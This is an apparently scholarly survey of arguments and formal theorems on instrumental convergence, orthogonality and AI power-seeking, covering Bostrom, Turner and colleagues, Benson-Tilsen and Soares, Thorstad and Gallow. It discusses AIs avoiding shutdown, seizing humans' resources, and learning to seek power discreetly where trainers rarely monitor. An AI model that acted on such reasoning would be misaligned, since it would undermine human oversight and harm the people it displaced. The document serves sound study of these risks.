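Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reduce the argument to two premises, both of which they accept. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. But to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, meaning something like human intelligence and more of it. The second premise holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving goals the agent takes as given. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

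Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier because it considers only the board. Omohundro's chess robot considers more, since it realises that it needs electricity and must stop people from switching it off. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can reason so far beyond the board would never ask whether winning at chess is worth such measures.

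Müller and Cannon think the usual story about superintelligence draws an arbitrary line between what the machine can and can't work out. Their example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. In that story, it can work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly can't work out that stabbing people hurts them and that it should therefore avoid doing so, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

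The argument doesn't need such a line, though. AlphaGo+++ could, like a torturer, know that stabbing hurts people and not care. Müller and Cannon consider this reply, which is related to David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Bostrom says that Hume's view can support his thesis but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Müller and Cannon answer that defenders would have to show that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, and they ask whether an AI with no motivation would be dangerous. But AlphaGo+++ would be motivated to win at Go.

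A defender could also say that no goal is really better than any other, so there would be nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn about AI neither state this assumption nor argue for it. The assumption would also mean that when these people call human extinction a "risk", they are speaking only from within their own ethics.

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, which makes it plausible that a superintelligence could too. For people to be safe, it would have to do so reliably and end up with goals that protected them. Müller and Cannon don't assume that it would. They even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, perhaps without harming anyone. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument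 for existential risk from superintelligence, but add that they could be wrong and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very serious damage.

### More resources than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), asks what it means for acquiring resources to "promote" an agent's goals. If it means making success more likely, he points out, we have to say more likely than what. Comparing the action with doing nothing creates a problem if, for example, a job applicant is certain to get the job unless they contact the university. Doing nothing is then the best thing they can do, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

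Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

where P(G | A) is the probability of achieving the goal if the agent does A. He shows why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison. This sounds frightening, but it gives us a reason to worry only if those are likely to be his only choices.

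In the same way, Sharadin accepts that taking an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal. But an AI will rarely have to choose between those two options, and people could even guarantee it a basic income. The dangerous claim is that an extreme amount would help more than a moderate amount, and he thinks this is false for very many goals. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. An agent that wanted to be middle-class would have a reason to avoid extreme wealth.

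But his formula counts any increase in probability, however small. If a million dollars raised his chance of getting the gum from 99.99 to 99.991 per cent, perhaps because he could pay someone to open a closed shop, having the million rather than the dollar would promote his goal. An AI whose goal is 32 paperclips is in a similar position if more equipment makes it slightly more certain of its count. The gum example works mainly because he wants the gum right now, and getting a million dollars would take too long.

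Sharadin also thinks that if such reasons exist, they are usually very weak. This is probably a better objection, because even a small drawback or risk would then be enough to make an AI stop. But a weak reason can be enough for an agent with no opposing reasons, and an indifferent AI that nobody can resist may have very few. He concludes that arguments about instrumental convergence needn't scare us. That leaves open whether we should fear an AI whose goals require extreme resources, such as the open-ended goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

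Tarsney takes a middle position. He defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks this often won't help us predict what an AI will do. We can't always tell which of its options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He expects the idea to be more useful for predicting an AI that has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which is the kind of AI Bostrom's argument is about.

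### Whether an AI must keep its goals

Another objection concerns Bostrom's claim that a rational AI would try to keep its final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take suitable means to the goals it has, not to keep those goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it by the time it stops pursuing it, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

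In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal before she finishes unless she presses a button on the first day. If Southan and his co-authors are right, she can ignore the button without being irrational, because on the first day she is painting and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, since she still wants the wall to be blue then and pressing the button is necessary for that.

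Another way to see the disagreement is to ask which goal the agent uses to judge the future. A commenter in the same discussion contrasts two things an agent might maximise:

E[Σ V₀(s_t)] and E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

Here E is the expected value, s_t is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is what the agent values now, and V_t is what it will value at time t. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days, or switch after the first day to wanting and making 10 cakes a day. If it judges every day by its current goal of making paperclips, keeping that goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it has that day, and a cake is then worth as much as a paperclip is now, both plans are worth 1,000.

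The commenter points out that an AI of the second kind would immediately want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve, so it might not be much use to anyone. The commenter expects developers to build AIs that judge the future by the values they have now, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't.

Southan finds this plausible. He says the paper has a narrow target. He and his co-authors claim only that an AI would not be instrumentally irrational if it changed its goals, not that AIs will change them. So they remove one of Bostrom's general reasons for expecting fixed goals but leave his conclusion open. An AI whose goals might change next year could still take people's land this year. If the paper is right, an AI that started out caring about people could also stop caring without being instrumentally irrational.

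### Whether an advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Many versions of the argument treat the AI as an expected-utility maximiser. The usual justification, from Omohundro, is that a sufficiently advanced AI would rid itself of the inconsistencies that lead to guaranteed losses. Bales disputes this reasoning, and Tarsney is also sceptical of it, although he uses expected utility in his own model.

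One weak point is the step from avoiding losses to maximising. Omohundro describes a traveller whose circular preferences could keep her moving between three cities for ever. She could stop wasting money on tickets by refusing to return to any city she had left, without making her preferences any more consistent. An advanced AI might use similar rules to avoid losses without becoming a maximiser.

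Even if the reasoning worked, it wouldn't establish what the AI's goals were. An agent can maximise expected utility while caring only about green tea, or only about human welfare. An AI that doesn't maximise anything could still find money useful and take too much of it. So if Bales is right, an AI need not be dangerous in the particular way a maximiser is. The objection matters most when an AI's goals are modest, because it would then keep taking resources only if it never passed up a tiny gain.

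### Modest goals and an aversion to taking

None of these objections rules out a dominant AI taking everything. An AI with modest enough goals wouldn't take everything, so the possibility of such goals is an objection to the conclusion itself.

One proposal is to give the AI a bounded goal, which limits how good any outcome can be by the AI's own scale. This would prevent rapid swamping. If the AI could never gain more than 1 in total from paperclips, and counted disempowering humanity as a loss of 10, no number of paperclips would make up for that loss. But a bounded goal doesn't help if the AI gives people no weight. An AI with the bounded goal of making 32 paperclips might still use people's land to become slightly more certain of its count.

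Another proposal is satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best. If an AI is 99 per cent sure that it has 32 good paperclips, and 99 per cent is good enough, it can stop. However, a plan that covers the Earth with inspection equipment would also be good enough, and a pure satisficer has no reason to reject it. It might choose the smaller plan because it thought of that plan first or disliked effort, but people's safety would then depend on the order of its search or its dislike of effort.

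An aversion to taking what belongs to others would be more direct, and is close to what keeps Thorstad from robbing the bank. If further checks could raise the AI's chance of success by at most 0.01 in total, and it counted taking one farm as a loss of 0.02, it would never take a farm to check its paperclips. Even a fairly weak aversion could be enough if the AI had little to gain.

The difficulty is instilling it. Trainers could penalise an AI whenever they saw it seek power. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn that power-seeking often produces useful results that earn rewards, so the AI might learn to seek power discreetly, or in situations that nobody monitors closely. Suppose seeking power earns the AI 5 extra points on a task, and the trainers deduct 20 whenever they catch it. If they catch it half the time, it loses 5 points on average, so the training discourages power-seeking. If they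 catch it only a tenth of the time, it gains 3 points on average, and the training encourages power-seeking instead.

Trainers might be able to remove an AI's bad tendencies. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether doing this reliably will be hard, and cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained by reinforcement learning. But he also notes that an AI's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will be averse to power. If power-seeking is a default tendency and alignment is difficult, he argues, people shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying an AI that training has removed the tendency. This is much easier to establish than what Thorstad asks for, which is proof that most AIs would seek power catastrophically.

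An aversion might also be unstable. An AI that was reluctant to take land itself might build another machine that wasn't, unless its aversion extended to what its machines did. If Bostrom is right about goal preservation, an AI whose aversion did extend that far would make sure to keep it, though if Southan and his co-authors are right, rationality wouldn't require it to. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI could end up with thousands of strange preferences, its designers would have to limit every one that matters, because a single open-ended preference could give the AI a use for everything it could reach.

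## A formal model of an agent that is indifferent to the region humans occupy

Part of Bostrom's argument is simple enough to state mathematically. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) describe an agent that cares about some regions of its universe but not about the one where humans live, and work out when it would leave that region alone. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student, and Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, they aimed to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more precise and to test them in simple settings.

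Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to answer people such as Frank Tipler, who had claimed that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. They admit that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The model is still useful because formalizing the reasoning requires stating its assumptions.

### The parts of the model

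The universe consists of n separate regions, and time passes in steps. At each step, every region i is in some state s_i, and the agent chooses an action for it. The region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. One region might contain the agent's computers, another the asteroid belt, and another the surface of the Earth with everyone on it.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide freely among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. An action may use up resources, return them or yield new ones, and anything the agent doesn't allocate stays in the pool. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. For example, a smelter is a resource because it lets the agent turn ore into metal. The model can also cover space travel, if the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until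 it has acquired and used the resources needed to get there.

The agent cares only about the final state of the universe. It gives each region's final state a value and adds the values up:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

It then follows a plan with the highest total among all the plans its resources allow.

The agent is indifferent to the region humans occupy, h, if U_h(s) = U_h(s′) for any two states s and s′ that the region could be in. A thriving city and bare rock would then add the same amount to the agent's total utility.

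A null action yields no new resources. If the agent puts resources R into the region and gets resources R′ back, the action is null when

R′ ⊆ R

which means that everything in R′ was already in R. If the agent spends energy on repainting a bridge and gets nothing back, that is a null action, even though it changes the region.

An action preserves resources when R′ ⊇ R, so that the agent gets back at least everything it put in. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one also yields something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later return it. But their definition requires each action to return what it used within a single step, so a solar farm qualifies only if one step is long enough to build it and recover the energy.

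### Why extra resources never hurt the agent

Suppose the agent has a workable plan that takes only null actions in h, and that h offers a cheap lunch needing only resources the plan isn't using elsewhere. By the lemma, the agent can add the cheap lunch to its plan, and if it is indifferent to h, its total stays the same.

The proof compares the two versions of the plan over time. Both start with the same resources, and the cheap lunch always returns what it uses, so the version that includes it has at least as many resources as the other at every later step. The agent can therefore still do everything it was going to do in the other regions. The cheap lunch may change h, but this does not affect the total.

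This shows only that taking resources from h does the agent no harm. Leaving the region alone might be just as good. The main theorem says when it is worse. Let u be the best total the agent can get from the other regions without using anything from h. Suppose the cheap lunch would supply what the agent needs to carry out another plan, b, in those regions, and that

U(b) > u

Then every optimal plan includes at least one action in h that yields new resources. If the agent takes the cheap lunch and follows b, its total utility is U(b) plus the fixed value it gives to h. This is more than it can get by taking nothing from h, which is at most u plus the same fixed value.

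A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the human region to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that any change in h could make to its total. The conclusion still holds if

U(b) > u + Δ

In *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary by a computer science student, this result has the heading "Defection Threshold".

The main theorem doesn't show that the agent would strip the region or hurt anybody. Putting one solar panel in an empty desert would be enough to satisfy it, and so would buying electricity from the people who live in the region, since that also gives the agent something new. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in their discussion that the agent would strip the region whenever doing so yielded net resources.

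Repeating the argument brings us closer to their conclusion. A plan isn't optimal if it leaves a cheap lunch that the agent could use to increase its total. So the agent keeps taking resources until nothing left in the region would help it. How much it takes depends on how soon additional resources stop serving its goals.

### A case with two regions

Suppose an agent wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It has 10 units of energy in its own region, and each unit produces one digit, worth 1 to the agent. Using the human region takes 2 units of energy and yields 5. The agent gets 10 digits if it leaves the humans alone and 10 − 2 + 5 = 13 if it uses their region.

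The table shows how the choice changes when one detail is different.

| Situation | Total if it doesn't seize the region | Total if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent agent | 10 | 13 |
| It values the region's present state at 2 | 12 | 13 |
| It values the region's present state at 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Trade with the humans would bring 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Resistance raises the cost from 2 to 6 | 10 | 9 |
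| It has a million more units elsewhere | 1,000,010 | 1,000,013 |
| It wants only 10 digits | 10 | 10 |

When seizing the region would bring a net gain of 3, the agent leaves it alone only if it values the region's present state at least 3 more than the state it would be in after being seized, or if trade would bring a gain of at least 3. At exactly 3, both choices are equally good. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade as long as trade brought in more than force, but whether humans could offer a superintelligence that much is an economic question.

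Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the row with a million extra units to answer Tipler. Plentiful resources elsewhere increase both totals equally, so the human region is still worth 3. They note that each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living matter, equal to about ten days of that sunlight. To show that the agent would ignore the Earth, one would have to show that collecting its energy uses more resources than the energy provides, even though solar panels in the asteroid belt might well be a better use of resources. They find this hard to believe, since humans already collect the Earth's energy at a net gain.

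A better investment elsewhere might delay the agent's use of the human region. If the asteroid belt returned 8 units for the same 2, the agent would go there first. It would then have plenty of energy to use on the human region as well, unless it ran out of time.

An agent that wants only 10 digits has no reason to take the human region, but it has no reason to spare it either.

### When some concern is not enough

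Benson-Tilsen and Soares end with an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it weights each region, so a 1 may be worth more in one region than in another.

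Suppose the human region has a weight of zero, and the other regions have positive weights and together start with at least m zeros. Then every optimal plan burns all the bits in the human region or all but one. A plan that leaves two human bits unburned can always be improved. If a 0 remains in another region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside the human region, because the human region alone didn't supply enough energy to turn every 0 into a 1. The agent could have kept that bit, burned one of the two human bits in its place, and burned the other for the energy to make the kept bit a 1.

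Now suppose the agent gives the human region some weight. The region contains the bits 010010, and the people who live there prefer that pattern. If the weight is small and there are plenty of more valuable 0s elsewhere, the agent burns all six bits. If the weight is larger than any other region's, the agent burns bits elsewhere and turns the human region into 111111. The agent can always burn one 0 to turn another into a 1, so at most one 0 survives and the humans lose their pattern whatever the weight.

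The problem is that the agent cares about the number of 1s in the region, and the humans don't. If it gave its highest value to the pattern 010010, and gave the region enough weight, the humans would keep their pattern. The example shows that a concern for something in the human region may not protect people, but it doesn't show that a concern for what people themselves want would fail in the same way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that real human preferences are complicated and independent of the AI's, so an extreme outcome is unlikely to satisfy them, but their theorems don't prove this.

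### An agent with no opponents

The model contains only one agent that makes plans. Humans can appear in it only as part of how their region responds to the agent's actions. They might increase the resources the agent needs to use their region, as in the table, but they can't attack the agent's computers, because one region can affect another only through the resources the agent gets from it. The agent therefore risks nothing in its own region when it takes theirs.

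A risk of losing everything would change the result a great deal. Suppose that seizing the human region fails with probability p, and that failure leaves the agent with no digits at all. Seizing it is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × 13 > 10

so the agent holds back if the risk is above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. If it has a million more units elsewhere, it still gains only 3 by seizing the region but has far more to lose, and a risk of about three in a million is enough to stop it. Tipler's point about plentiful resources is therefore much stronger against an AI that humans can still hurt.

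The agent also knows exactly what each action will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, while practical systems have to rely on approximations. They expect a sufficiently powerful system to strip a region in the same way if it can work out how, but their model can't be used to predict when a particular system would start. The agent is not part of its own universe, so self-preservation is awkward to study with the model.

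Dividing the world into regions is another simplification, since nature has no such boundaries. If mining the Earth damaged something the agent valued on the Moon, the model would not account for it. Adding up separate values for the regions also rules out some preferences that could protect people, such as wanting at least one inhabited planet to survive without caring which. And because only the final state counts, the model cannot represent an agent that objects to theft itself unless the region's state includes a record of who took what.

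Tarsney thinks that such specific assumptions limit how far the model can support a general thesis about AI. A commenter on the *Walkthrough* objected to its claim that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had proved instrumental convergence. The commenter wrote that they had built a toy model in which it happens, and that people still had to ask how much the result depends on the details and how it relates to reality. The *Walkthrough*'s author agreed to change the wording. The commenter still expected instrumental convergence to occur in a wide range of toy models.

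The assumptions are less restrictive if we apply the model only to a singleton. Bostrom's singleton can by definition stop any threat to its position, and *Superintelligence 8* describes it as internally coordinated and without opponents. A superintelligent singleton would closely resemble the agent in the model, though it would still be uncertain about some things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it is reasonable to expect an AI to cooperate with humans if it isn't much more powerful than all of them together. They are warning about an AI that has gained a decisive strategic advantage. We can use the model to infer something about what such an AI would do, but not to predict whether one will ever exist.

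### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible that an AI with no concern for humans would treat them badly, but he doesn't think a theorem was needed to show this. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the argument for existential risk is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people. His version of the model adds up values over time, while the original counts only the final state, but his objections don't depend on this difference.

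He therefore accepts the part of the model that matters most for Bostrom's indifferent singleton. But he disputes whether AIs would be anything like that singleton, and the model is no evidence that they would, because it assumes indifference from the start.

The theorem about agents with some concern for the human region applies more widely, and shows that such an agent will take resources from people if it can gain enough elsewhere. Thorstad replies that this is an ordinary trade-off, and that most decision-makers should sometimes move resources from one place to another. The worrying trade-offs are those that would permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares haven't shown that an AI is likely to make them. Philosophers have long discussed ways to avoid terrible trade-offs, such as forbidding certain acts whatever their benefits or giving extra weight to whoever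 is worst off. Thorstad asks why an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would be too simple to use these methods. But the AI might understand them and not want to follow them.

Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe. He would expect human designers to give the human region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. An agent that counts 1s would still turn the pattern 010010 into 111111, so the designers would also have to get right what the agent values. Thorstad is right, though, that nothing in the model shows that they would fail.

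Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't seem to have published a reply. Thorstad's 2026 paper is mainly about a later theorem on agents with unknown goals, though a footnote mentions that a longer version also argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. They already accept in their paper that powerful AI systems need not be dangerous, since designers could give an AI the right goals or avoid building one that maximises anything. But they warn that an AI that seeks only a good enough result might get it by building another AI that does maximise.

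Thorstad suggests some simpler safeguards. An AI could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's value by γ. If seizing the human region is worth 13 and γ is 0.1, it counts for only 1.3, while leaving the region alone, with a γ of 1, counts for 10. This method fails when the AI has enough to gain. If seizing the region were worth a million, it would still count for 100,000, and even multiplying by γ² would leave 10,000. Thorstad also suggests that the AI could ignore any act for which γ is too low. This would work however much the AI stood to gain, as long as its designers could make it follow the rule and estimate γ honestly. They would also have to stop it from raising γ by persuading people that losing their land would be no catastrophe.

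## Theorems about agents whose goals are unknown

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent doesn't care about the region humans occupy. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is more ambitious, because it is a prediction about agents whose goals we don't know. Several researchers have tried to prove something like it by working out what an agent would do under most of the goals it could have.

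### How a theorem can speak of "most goals"

There are infinitely many possible goals, and we can think up one to suit almost any action. For example, an AI whose only goal was to be off would help people switch it off.

One way round this is to take a single goal and shuffle the values it gives to different outcomes. Suppose an AI can settle in one of three states: switched off, in a library or in a garden. It values one of them at 5, one at 2 and one at 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers. The AI prefers being off in the two where being off is worth 5, and prefers the library or the garden in the other four. For any three different values, two-thirds of the ways of shuffling them favour staying on.

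*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) was presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and is now the best-known formal work on the subject. It calls all the shuffled versions of a goal its orbit. Option A is better than option B for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many versions make A better as make B better. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half.

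Every version counts equally, however likely anyone is to build an AI with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and it later became the basis of an important objection.

### Power in a world with two rooms

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to collect rewards. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its action determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that makes the total as high as possible.

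They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they measure by how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get from s under a reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

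The main example is a tiny world with two rooms. The agent starts between them and can go left, go right or enter a shutdown state, and it can never come back from any of these. Each room contains two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state for as long as it likes, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one. If it prefers the other, it has to keep leaving and returning to it.

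Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state the agent gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power there is 1/2. Inside the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, whose reward averages 2/3. Its power in the left-hand room is in between, about 0.58 if γ is close to 1.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results. One is that a state with more options has at least as much power for most goals, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. One state counts as having more options than another only if swapping the labels of some states turns everything the agent could do from the second into part of what it could do from the first. The right-hand room has more options than the left-hand room in this sense. If a reward function favours going left, exchanging the rewards of matching states in the two rooms produces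 one that favours going right. The result holds at every discount rate, but few realistic environments match so exactly.

The other result applies to many more environments, but only to agents that care about their average reward in the long run, and so about where they end up rather than what happens on the way. For most goals, such an agent ends up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities, again provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, so for most goals the agent avoids it if it has other states to settle in. If it could settle in any of 1,000 states with different values, including shutdown, shutdown would be best in only one in 1,000 of the shuffled versions.

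The video game Pac-Man is a less artificial example. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual scoring. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most have nothing to do with eating dots.

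This definition of power does not guarantee that agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. If its rewards are random, moving to the less powerful state is twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Neither result is about taking resources from anyone. Turner and colleagues come closest to Bostrom's claim about resources in an unproved conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to gain power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They add that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

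Their theorems assume that the agent can see the whole state of its world and behaves optimally, but real tasks hide a lot of information and trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but write that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

The main definition of power assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which is a demanding assumption. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about. A position with a few excellent options that the agent will never find might then give it less power than one with several decent options that are easy to find.

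Later work moved away from optimal policies. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli published a theorem in 2022 about "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that someone can give a different goal by changing a setting. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár applied the approach to trained agents in 2023. Tarsney points out that all these theorems still make fairly specific assumptions about goals, namely that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards or has had training that pushes it towards doing so.

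### Why a count of goals may not predict behaviour

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the argument supports the wrong premise. A theorem about shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower anybody, since it might want to stay on to keep saving whales. Resistance to shutdown would explain only why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is a good position for achieving one's goals, so we can't tell whether it threatens people without knowing the goals.

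This criticism of the theorems is fair, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an AI that wants to stay on has some reason to stop people from switching it off. If it succeeded, people would lose an important kind of control, though they might keep resources such as their farms.

Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and by Turner and colleagues' own theorem most goals will favour going there. People could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

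This is hard to believe, and the natural reply is that a clever agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. That reply undermines the counting argument, because the result depends on which states the agent treats as different. Suppose an agent can settle in one of two states in a room or one of 98 in Dreamland. If all 100 have different values, the best one is in Dreamland in 98 per cent of the shuffled versions. If the agent values all 98 Dreamland states alike, there are only three values to assign, and Dreamland gets the highest in a third of the versions.

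A defender could say that the futures open to an AI that stays on differ in ways that matter to many goals, while different ways of counting sheep don't. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what AIs are likely to care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such claim.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. There are 24 ways to shuffle those numbers, and 18 make a crime the best option. But his upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and adding more crimes to the list would hardly change that. So the count doesn't mean that he has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime, or even that he is lucky not to be a criminal.

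Turner and colleagues partly agree. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that in practice designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The model can't be used to work out how hard, because it doesn't include designers or training.

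### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses probabilities instead of shuffling. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and works out what she would probably choose if her desires were random. He suspects that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it, but he assumes random desires for the sake of argument.

Sia gives a number D(W) to every way W that the world could turn out. Her desires count as random if they meet three conditions. First, we expect the same value, μ, for every world. Second, values equally far above and below μ are equally likely. Third, learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another, however similar.

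Gallow proves that, for any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Every set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above μ is the same distance below it, and vice versa. If Sia would prefer building a power station to planting a tree under one set of desires, Sia would prefer planting the tree under its mirror image.

This doesn't mean that every action is equally likely to be her favourite when she has three or more to choose from. Gallow finds three biases, and the first is towards actions that leave less to chance. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W when Sia performs action A, he measures how little A leaves to chance by

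‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

This is 1 if the result is certain, about 0.71 if two worlds are equally likely and about 0.32 if ten are. If an action could lead to ten worlds, Sia will usually like some and dislike others, so the action's expected value tends to stay close to μ. A predictable action is more likely to be the best choice, and also more likely to be the worst. To prove this, Gallow also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. He doesn't think the bias would generally lead Sia towards resources or technology, because the results of technological progress are hard to predict.

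Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will later choose between a and b, and that changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she can pick whichever of two worlds she likes better. If she changes them, she gets a third world. If the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best world is one she can reach by keeping her desires. Bostrom was right to include this tendency on his list, at least for decisions of this kind.

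The other bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Imagine that Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits on the first day.

A bias towards later choices can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to many more choices, random desires make her more likely to play.

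Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. It is also unclear whether the biases he does find would lead a superintelligent agent to get rid of humans. Humans might threaten the agent's future choices, but they also create choices for it, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

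### An action that improves Sia's later prospects

In the discussion of an online draft of Gallow's paper, a commenter objected that his models contain no actions like the ones on Bostrom's list. The point of acquiring resources or technology is to put yourself in a better position later. The commenter proposed a world of 1,000 numbers that lasts for a million steps. Sia can change one number by 0.01 at each step, or she can spend the first step improving her technology and then change one number by 0.1 at each later step. The commenter expected the technology to be worth having for most random goals.

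Gallow replied that his theorem covers this case if Sia chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. For any two plans, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. He wasn't sure what she would do overall. There might be more plans that begin by gaining power, which would favour them, but their results might also be less predictable, which would count against them.

The commenter answered that we should ask whether the best of all the plans is likely to begin with better technology, rather than compare two particular plans. In the prize game, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fifth as the fifth to the first, but she is still 90 per cent likely to wait on the first day. Similarly, the best plan could almost always begin with better technology even if Sia were equally likely to prefer either plan in every pair.

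The commenter is right about the logic, but the example works only if Sia values similar worlds similarly, which Gallow doesn't assume. The technology in the example lets her make larger changes but doesn't give her more plans to choose from. If her desires for different worlds are independent, a world very different from the current one is no more likely to be wonderful than a similar one, so being able to make larger changes doesn't help her. Under the added assumption, it does help. For example, changing the temperature of a house by a hundredth of a degree makes almost no difference to the people who live there, and they would gain much more from being able to change it by ten degrees.

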